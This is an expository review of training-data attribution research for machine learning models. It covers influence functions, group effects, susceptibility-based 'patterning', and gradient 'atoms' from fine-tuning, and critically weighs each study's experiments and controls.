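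| Medical images | 0.57 (0.39) | 0.62 (0.60) | 0.73 (0.58) |
| Medical time series | 0.64 (0.60) | 0.65 (0.55) | 0.81 (0.90) |

On a second benchmark, SpotCheck, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85% for the best alternative. But its false discovery rate was also higher, at 15% compared with 7%.

These scores show that the groups match known errors, but they don't show that the opponents caused those errors. An experiment on hand x-rays tests the causes more directly. The researchers trained models to sort x-rays into five age groups, after adding a tag, stripe or blur to every training image from the mid-puberty group. The test images had no mark, and InfEmbed found a group of misclassified mid-puberty images each time. About 80% of the group's opponents were marked training images. Training images of the correct class would normally help, so the mark probably made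 them harmful.

### Adding up a group's influence

The influence formula describes the effect of removing a single example, which barely changes a large dataset. Removing all the examples that might have produced a component is a much bigger change.

Suppose a model consists of one number, fitted by least squares to ten data points, of which eight are 0 and two are 10. The best fit is their average, 2, and removing both 10s moves it to 0. With half the squared error as the loss, each 10 has a gradient of −8, and the ten points have a total curvature of 10. The influence estimate of the change is −16/10 = −1.6, which is smaller than the true change of −2 because the estimate still includes the curvature from the two removed points. Using only the remaining curvature gives the exact answer, −16/8 = −2, but in a larger model this correction requires inverting a new curvature matrix for every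 group.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, compared the estimated effect of removing a group of training examples with the actual effect, measured by retraining. They used logistic regression models on five datasets, with 1,700 groups per dataset, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. Some groups consisted of examples with similar gradients, much like the groups that share a component. The estimates were often far from the true effects and usually too small, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. The paper also constructs cases where the ranking fails, so the accuracy of the ranking depends on the data.

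Redundancy is a more serious problem in neural networks. If 1,000 training sentences state the same fact, removing one may not change the model, but removing all of them erases the fact. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that adding individual scores ignores such interactions and can overcount near-duplicates. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a term for each pair of examples.

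The linear datamodeling score, a common accuracy test, is of little help with this problem. In the version described by *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), researchers retrain a model on 100 subsets that each contain half the training data. They add up the influences of the examples in each subset and check whether the totals rank the subsets in the same order as the measured test losses. But if 1,000 sentences teach a fact and the subsets are random, each subset contains about 500 of them, so the test doesn't measure the effect of removing them all.

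### Influence in language models

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the right training data when the answer is known. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus minus the sentences that their filters matched to the property. They took test items that only the first model got right and checked how many of the ten most influential training sentences had the property.

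The models were versions of GPT-2 trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For the largest model, the best method's share of correct sentences ranged from 86% for phrases such as "there are few" to 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and was at most 35% for facts. K-FAC was the most consistent method, and comparing gradients without whitening was consistently the worst. A simple keyword search did better on reflexive pronouns, scoring 100%.

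Tracing facts to training data was difficult partly because their source is hard to isolate. Among facts with enough support in Wikipedia, removing the supporting sentences reduced accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Of the most influential sentences for the facts the model lost, 66% mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. Some of the sentences that didn't mention both may still be real influences, since a model can learn to favour an answer simply because it is common.

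Dai and colleagues tested such apparent misses by retraining. They studied 15 grammatical patterns with models of 67 million parameters trained on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that directly contained it and ranked the rest by influence. They treated the top 60,000, about 2.5% of the corpus, as indirect evidence for the pattern. One was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which supports correct pronoun choice in more complicated sentences.

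They then trained new models without this group, starting from the same initial weights and using the same data order. For comparison, they trained others without 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. Removing the influential group lowered accuracy more than removing the random sentences did, for every pattern and each of the five sets of initial weights. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

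Removing a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing another pattern's evidence. For the five patterns with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 direct examples did less harm than removing the indirect evidence. Looking for training sentences that resemble a component's top examples could therefore miss the data that matters most.

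This is strong evidence that influence can identify groups that matter, at least in small models. But influence scores don't necessarily predict the size of the effect, and Dai and colleagues caution that the scores may miss groups of redundant sentences. The biggest losses were mostly on patterns the models had barely learned, so the method may work less well for robust behaviour.

### Patterning

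*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) links components to training data most directly. It starts from susceptibilities, the measure that Gordon and colleagues used to cluster tokens. A susceptibility also predicts how giving a training token more weight would affect a part of the model, such as an attention head, and estimating it doesn't require inverting a Hessian.

These numbers form a matrix, with a row for each head and a column for each token, that SVD can split into components. Each component pairs a pattern across the training tokens with a pattern across the heads. To first order, increasing the tokens' weights in proportion to the token pattern shifts the heads along the head pattern. This is a prediction about training that an NPEFF component doesn't provide.

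Wang and Murfet tested such a link in a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters. One component linked repeated phrases in the text to the induction circuit, a set of heads that continue a phrase by copying what followed it earlier. They multiplied the loss on the relevant tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four new models for each setting. At 0, the induction heads almost entirely failed to develop. At 4, they appeared sooner, and the models often had three of them instead of the usual one or two.

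A model predictably fails to learn to repeat phrases when it gets no training signal from the repeated tokens. A second experiment had a less obvious result. The researchers trained small transformers to judge whether parentheses were correctly nested. The training data also fitted a simpler rule, that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal. Using susceptibilities, the researchers identified training sequences that should favour one rule over the other, even though both rules classified them identically.

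Adding sequences that were correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses made all 100 retrained models learn the counting rule. Their average accuracy on test sequences that only the nesting rule classifies correctly fell from 0.310 to 0.004. A different addition, meant to favour nesting, raised this accuracy to 0.497, as predicted. It was supposed to work by making the counting solution more complex by the researchers' measure, but it made the nesting solution simpler instead. The explanation may have been wrong because the change to the data was too large for a first-order estimate.

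In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a 9-billion-parameter reward model. Reward models score the answers of other language models during training, and often prefer long ones. To reduce this bias, the researchers reweighted 74,508 pairs of preferred and rejected answers and retrained the model. Its accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on cases where the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted, but fell by 14.0 points on cases where the correct answer was longer or more heavily formatted.

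Accuracy also fell by 44.1 points on questions that the preferred answer addressed and the rejected answer refused. Looking for the cause in the weights, the researchers found 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 overall. When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and retrained the model, the gain on the difficult cases remained and the loss of accuracy shrank to 13.3 points, so the low weights accounted for about two-thirds of the original loss.

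The result shows that the approach can work in a large model, but it takes a lot of compute. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, before any retraining. The weights also improved smaller and larger models from the same Gemma 2 family, by 16.0 and 13.6 points on the difficult cases, but a Llama model gained only 2.8 points.

### Retraining without a component's data

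The same kind of experiment could test where an NPEFF component came from:

1. Calculate the influence of each training example through the component and select the examples with the highest scores.
2. Select comparison groups of the same size: random examples of similar length, examples that share words with the component's top examples, and examples with high scores for a different component.
3. Train a new model without each group, using the original initial weights and data order. Repeat this with several sets of initial weights.
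4. Compare the new models' predictions on examples that depend on the component but played no part in selecting the groups.
5. Check whether the component still appears in the new models.

If the behaviour weakens much more without the selected group than without the comparison groups, the selected group helped produce it. If nothing changes, the selected group may be irrelevant, or the model may have learned the same thing from other data. Removing progressively larger groups would help tell these explanations apart.

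The last step is difficult because a direction in one network's weights may mean something different in another, so the researcher would have to match components by the examples that have high coefficients. NPEFF's coefficients also vary between runs on the same model, so a component that seems to disappear after retraining might have disappeared anyway. The researcher could measure how often that happens by retraining models on the full data.

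The predictions and the component can also change separately. In the popcorn example, training on reviews in which the word predicts a positive label would give the word a large weight, and removing those reviews would return the weight to zero. The model would then stop using the word, but NPEFF could still find a component for it.

Retraining takes a lot of compute even for small models. The experiments by Dai and colleagues used 270 models of 67 million parameters each and took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning datasets are easier to test because they are usually much smaller than pretraining datasets. Every fine-tuning run can also start from the same pretrained weights, which should make components easier to match between models.

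## What has decomposing training gradients shown about fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning datasets are often small enough that researchers can compute a gradient for every training document. In *Gradient Atoms*, J Rosser of the University of Oxford did this for 5,000 documents and decomposed the gradients into shared components, called atoms.

Influence functions score each document by its effect on a behaviour the researcher has already chosen. Rosser argues that this misrepresents fine-tuning. A model learns arithmetic because hundreds of examples push its weights in roughly the same direction, so the shared direction is a better unit of analysis than the single document. Decomposing the gradients might also reveal behaviours nobody had thought to look for.

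### From gradients to atoms

Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a Google language model that already followed instructions, on instructions and responses covering arithmetic, grammar, code, creative writing and other tasks. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains pairs of thin matrices whose products are added to them. There were 136 of these thin matrices, with 2.2 million parameters in total.

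The decomposition has six steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the fine-tuned model's loss on each document.
2. For each LoRA matrix, keep the part of the gradient that lies along the 50 directions with the highest estimated curvature. Whiten it by dividing each entry by the square root of the curvature in that direction. This leaves 6,800 numbers per document.
3. Scale each document's numbers to a total length of 1.
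4. Learn 500 atoms with sparse dictionary learning, which approximates each gradient as a weighted sum of a few atoms.
5. Score each atom's coherence, which is the average cosine similarity between the original, unwhitened gradients of its top 20 documents.
6. Map each atom back to the 2.2 million parameters by reversing the projection.

The curvature estimates come from EKFAC, a refinement of the K-FAC approximation. A LoRA matrix has about 16,000 parameters on average, so keeping 50 directions discards most of the space. The atoms can't represent anything that documents share only in the discarded directions.

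In its standard form, dictionary learning minimises half the squared error plus a penalty times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Suppose a gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the only atom. Without a penalty, the best coefficient is 0.5. With a penalty of 0.1, which Rosser used, it is 0.4. If the similarity were 0.08 with the same penalty, the coefficient would be exactly zero.

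At this setting, a typical atom has nonzero coefficients for about 100 documents. With a penalty of 0.01, that number rises to about 2,500, half the dataset, and the atoms blend unrelated patterns. With a penalty of 1, Rosser found that every coefficient was zero. This would happen with any dataset, because two vectors of length 1 can't have a similarity above 1.

The process took about 25 minutes, not counting the curvature estimates. Rosser presents this as saving time over influence functions, which need a new round of scoring for each behaviour. The saving is modest if the researcher stores the compressed gradients, because scoring another behaviour then takes only its gradient and 5,000 dot products. The more important advantage is that the researcher doesn't have to specify the behaviours.

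### What the documents in an atom share

Five atoms had a coherence above 0.5:

| Top documents | Coherence | Documents with a nonzero coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia with one-word or numeric answers | 0.725 | 139 |
| Grammar and sentence editing | 0.672 | 110 |
| Yes/no and true/false questions | 0.647 | 156 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.643 | 124 |
| Sorting items into categories | 0.614 | 176 |

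These atoms involve at most 705 documents, or 14% of the dataset. Another 38 atoms had a coherence between 0.1 and 0.5, and the remaining 457 (91%) were below 0.1.

Rosser described the 50 most coherent atoms after reading the top 20 documents for each, and concluded that the atoms correspond to types of task more than to topics. For example, trivia questions about science and history can share an atom if both have one-word answers. Some tasks have several atoms, such as grammar correction with three and code with five, which may reflect differences in sentence complexity or programming language. Bulleted and numbered lists have separate atoms. A few descriptions suggest a less uniform group, such as one that combines code, translations and operations on sets.

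Rosser didn't check these descriptions with a rating study like Matena and Raffel's, in which people also judged random groups. Rosser also doesn't report how much of the gradients the atoms leave unexplained.

The low coherence scores are hard to interpret, because a group with a low score could still share a real pattern. If each gradient in a group consists of a shared direction plus an unrelated remainder, the gradients' average cosine similarity equals the fraction of their squared length that lies along the shared direction. A coherence of 0.1 would then mean that the shared direction accounts for 10% of the squared length.

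Coherence can also miss a pattern because Rosser computes it from unwhitened gradients, while the atoms come from whitened ones. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and two documents have gradients (5, 3) and (−5, 3). Their cosine similarity is −0.47. Whitening turns them into (0.5, 3) and (−0.5, 3), with a similarity of 0.95. One atom could fit both documents well and still have negative coherence. Some of the 457 atoms with low scores may therefore be meaningful, but we can't tell which from Rosser's results.

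### Shared procedures or shared formats?

Rosser relates the preference for task types to a study of procedural knowledge (knowledge of how to do something). In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to rank 5 million pretraining documents for two models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. They compared 40 factual questions with 40 simple mathematical ones for each model.

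Documents that influenced one mathematical question often had a similar influence on others that needed the same procedure with different numbers. This was mostly not true of factual questions. The smaller model's 500 most influential documents included the answer for 55% of the factual questions, but for only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For questions about the slope of a line, the top 100 documents included code or a formula for calculating a slope for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

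These results offer only loose support for Rosser's interpretation. Ruis and colleagues studied pretraining data and left out the influence of fine-tuning data. Their procedures, such as calculating a slope, were also more specific than most atoms. Yes/no questions, for example, can require many different procedures.

Ruis and colleagues also checked whether the mathematical questions shared influential documents just because the questions looked alike. Similarly worded questions that needed no reasoning mostly didn't show the same pattern. Some of the effect seemed to come from how the reasoning steps were formatted, but most appeared to come from the procedure.

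Format appears to matter much more than content in fine-tuning gradients. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* by rewriting each of five sets of benchmark questions, including trivia, school mathematics and code, in seven answer formats. The formats fell into three classes: yes/no or true/false, a choice of four options, and structured text. The rewriting let them compare the same questions in different formats, and different questions in the same format.

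One study averaged the cosine similarity between the gradients of two datasets, then corrected for how much the gradients varied within each dataset. For example, if the average similarity is 0.08 between two datasets and 0.2 within each, the corrected similarity is 0.08/0.2 = 0.4. The corrected similarity was about 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same format, but about zero between versions of the same benchmark in different classes of format. This pattern held across eight models from four families, and at checkpoints throughout pretraining.

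LESS selects fine-tuning examples whose gradients resemble those of a target benchmark. Kim and colleagues found that when the target was a multiple-choice benchmark, LESS selected examples with single-letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the available data, even though none of the data came from that benchmark.

This suggests another explanation for Rosser's most coherent atoms. Trivia, yes/no questions, arithmetic and sorting into categories all tend to have very short answers, and even the arithmetic atom's coherence might come largely from its answers being numbers. However, Kim and colleagues didn't whiten their gradients, so their result applies more directly to Rosser's coherence scores than to the atoms. Fine-tuning on the same questions in several formats would show whether the atoms depend on the question or the format.

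### Changing the model along an atom

Rosser tested five atoms by moving the weights along them, much as Matena and Raffel did with NPEFF components. The sign of an atom is arbitrary, so Rosser tried both directions, with five step sizes in each. The changed models answered 100 questions for each atom, about 60 that invited the behaviour and about 40 that were neutral. A program counted how many answers matched a simple pattern, such as at least two lines that begin with a bullet.

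| Behaviour | Coherence | Before the change | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Code blocks | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Refusal | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

Here, "refusal" means asking for missing information, as in "Please provide the input", not declining harmful requests. Code fell only to 28%, although Rosser describes all five behaviours as falling to near zero.

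The increase in bulleted lists is the strongest result. A rate of 94% means the model used bullets for at least about 34 of the 40 neutral questions, so the change had a large effect even on questions that didn't call for a list. Rosser also reports that the rate moved steadily with the step size in both directions.

The other increases are less convincing. The table gives the highest and lowest rates from ten settings. If a rate near 50% came from 100 independent answers, chance alone would typically move it by about 5 percentage points, and the highest of ten such rates would be nearly 8 points too high on average. The answers aren't independent, because every setting used the same questions, but gains of 1 and 5 points are still too small to interpret. Rosser attributes the small gain for numbered lists to a ceiling, since the model already used them for 58% of the questions. This is doubtful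 because the bulleted lists also spread to the neutral questions.

The decreases are large, but a damaged model could produce them too. In the yes/no test, the model became incoherent at large step sizes, and an incoherent answer is unlikely to start with "yes" or "no". When refusals fell to 0%, the model answered "Okay." to requests with missing information instead of asking for it, so it hadn't become more helpful.

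A comparison with random weight changes of the same size would show how much of this is damage, but Rosser reports no such control. *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) does include one, and applies a similar idea to models that generate images. It generates many images from one prompt, then computes gradients for how the representation of a word in the prompt would have to change to turn one image into another. It decomposes these gradients into directions, some of which correspond to recognisable variations, such as different kinds of elf.

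Moving the word's representation along one of these directions changed the image about three times as much as moving it the same distance in a random direction. For pictures of cats, the average perceptual distance was 0.230, compared with 0.068 for a random direction. Skierś and colleagues also tested a small model trained on artificial images of shapes, for which they knew the correct set of directions. About 95% of the space their method recovered was correct for squares and triangles, and 73% for circles, which varied in more ways.

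Random directions are a fairly easy control to beat, because most directions in a large space have little effect on the output. Stricter controls for atoms would be the average gradient of a random group of training documents and the average gradient of all documents with bulleted lists. If the bulleted-list average worked as well as the bulleted-list atom, dictionary learning would be useful for finding the behaviour but wouldn't provide a better direction for changing it.

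Coherence did not predict how well an atom worked. The atom for yes/no answers had by far the highest coherence score of the five but raised its behaviour by only 12 points, while the two list atoms had the same score and very different effects. Rosser suggests that the effect also depends on how often the model already shows the behaviour. Five atoms are too few to separate these factors. All five were among the 43 most coherent, so the test provides no evidence about the other 457.

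The tests measured only the form of the answers. A test of ability could have moved the weights along the atoms for arithmetic and grammar and checked whether the answers became more or less accurate. Without such a test, the results show only that some atoms control how the model presents its answers, as Kim and colleagues' findings would predict.

### What "attribution" means here

*Gradient Atoms* attributes an atom to the documents with nonzero coefficients for it, which are those whose gradients contain the atom's direction. Rosser didn't retrain the model with any group of documents removed, so the attribution doesn't show that these documents taught the model the behaviour.

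*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which traces the behaviour of models for tabular data to the artificial tasks they learned from, makes the same distinction. It argues that gradient similarity alone is not evidence that data contributed to a behaviour, and tests attributions by removing data. Among tasks that share a known mechanism, it removes either the highest-scoring ones or the same number chosen at random, and compares the results. The equivalent test for the bulleted-list atom would remove its 143 documents in one run and 143 other documents with bulleted lists in another.

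Two features of Rosser's experiment make such a test especially necessary. First, the gradients are computed on the model after fine-tuning, so they show how training on each document would change it further. A document the model has already learned well has a small gradient, but scaling the gradients to length 1 hides this. Second, Gemma-3 4B could follow instructions before the experiment, so it may already have been able to write lists, do arithmetic and ask for missing information. Rosser doesn't report how often the original model showed the five behaviours, so the results don't show which of them fine-tuning added or strengthened.

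Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on datasets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong, such as bad medical advice. Training of this kind can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers grouped the documents by which sparse autoencoder features were active on them, then estimated each group's influence on a direction in the model's activations that represents an "evil" persona. They removed the most influential groups and retrained the model.

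The retrained model scored lower for evil, as judged by another language model, and the reduction was greater than when ordinary influence functions chose the groups. Training on only the 10–20% of documents that ranked highest individually could produce a more evil model than training on the full dataset. The groups came from activations, so the result doesn't validate atoms, but it shows that shared features can identify fine-tuning data that affects the model's behaviour.

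Influence estimates that work well in one setting may not work in another. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or removing data. But when Ruis and colleagues removed high-influence fine-tuning documents and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random or by gradient similarity.

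### Training on groups with similar gradients

Other researchers have used gradient clusters to improve fine-tuning. Their results provide indirect evidence of whether the groups matter for learning. *GradientSpace* trains a separate set of LoRA matrices, called an expert, on each cluster, and a small text classifier chooses one expert for each new question. The table gives the accuracy for Llama 2 7B on a mixture of finance, stories, code and mathematics, and on two mathematical benchmarks.

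| Training data | Mixture | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, one set of LoRA matrices | 48.1% | 47.6% | 28.4% |
| Random clusters | 38.3% | 35.4% | 24.3% |
| Clusters of similar text | 53.3% | 53.1% | 32.9% |
| Clusters of similar gradients | 59.1% | 54.7% | 46.8% |

Random clusters did worse than no clusters, so the gains didn't come from just having several experts. Gradient clusters also did better than text clusters, although the difference on GSM8K was small. Some gradient clusters combined examples from different subjects, such as one that contained words typical of both programming and finance.

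*GradientSpace* presents this as evidence that gradients reveal similarities in learning that the text does not. In a test on 500 sentence pairs, gradient similarity had little relation to text similarity. Yet the classifier, which is given only the text of a question, chose the right expert 99.4% of the time. The clusters must therefore correspond closely to something in the text, even if ordinary text similarity doesn't group the examples the same way.

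*Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* uses gradient clusters to make a model's answers more varied. The researchers label the training examples by cluster so that they can later request answers of each type. This can help because a model that attempts a problem many times often repeats the same unsuccessful approach. Suppose one approach always fails on a problem and another works half the time, but the model chooses the second in only 5% of its attempts. Four attempts then have about a 10% chance of including a correct answer. Using each approach twice raises the chance to 75%.

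Rosser cites this work as confirmation that gradient clustering recovers functional groups, with an F1 score of 98.7% (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 100%). The test used solutions to mathematical problems written by two language models, and the clustering grouped the solutions by which model had written them. The two models may reason differently, but they also differ in style, so the score doesn't show that the clusters reflect ways of reasoning.

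The researchers also clustered a general dataset of mathematical solutions that had no known groups. Compared with ordinary training, training with those clusters improved the chance of finding a correct answer in repeated attempts by up to 10%. They did not compare it with training with random clusters. In an earlier experiment on a number puzzle, where they grouped solutions by search algorithm, random groups had sometimes helped too, though less than the real ones.
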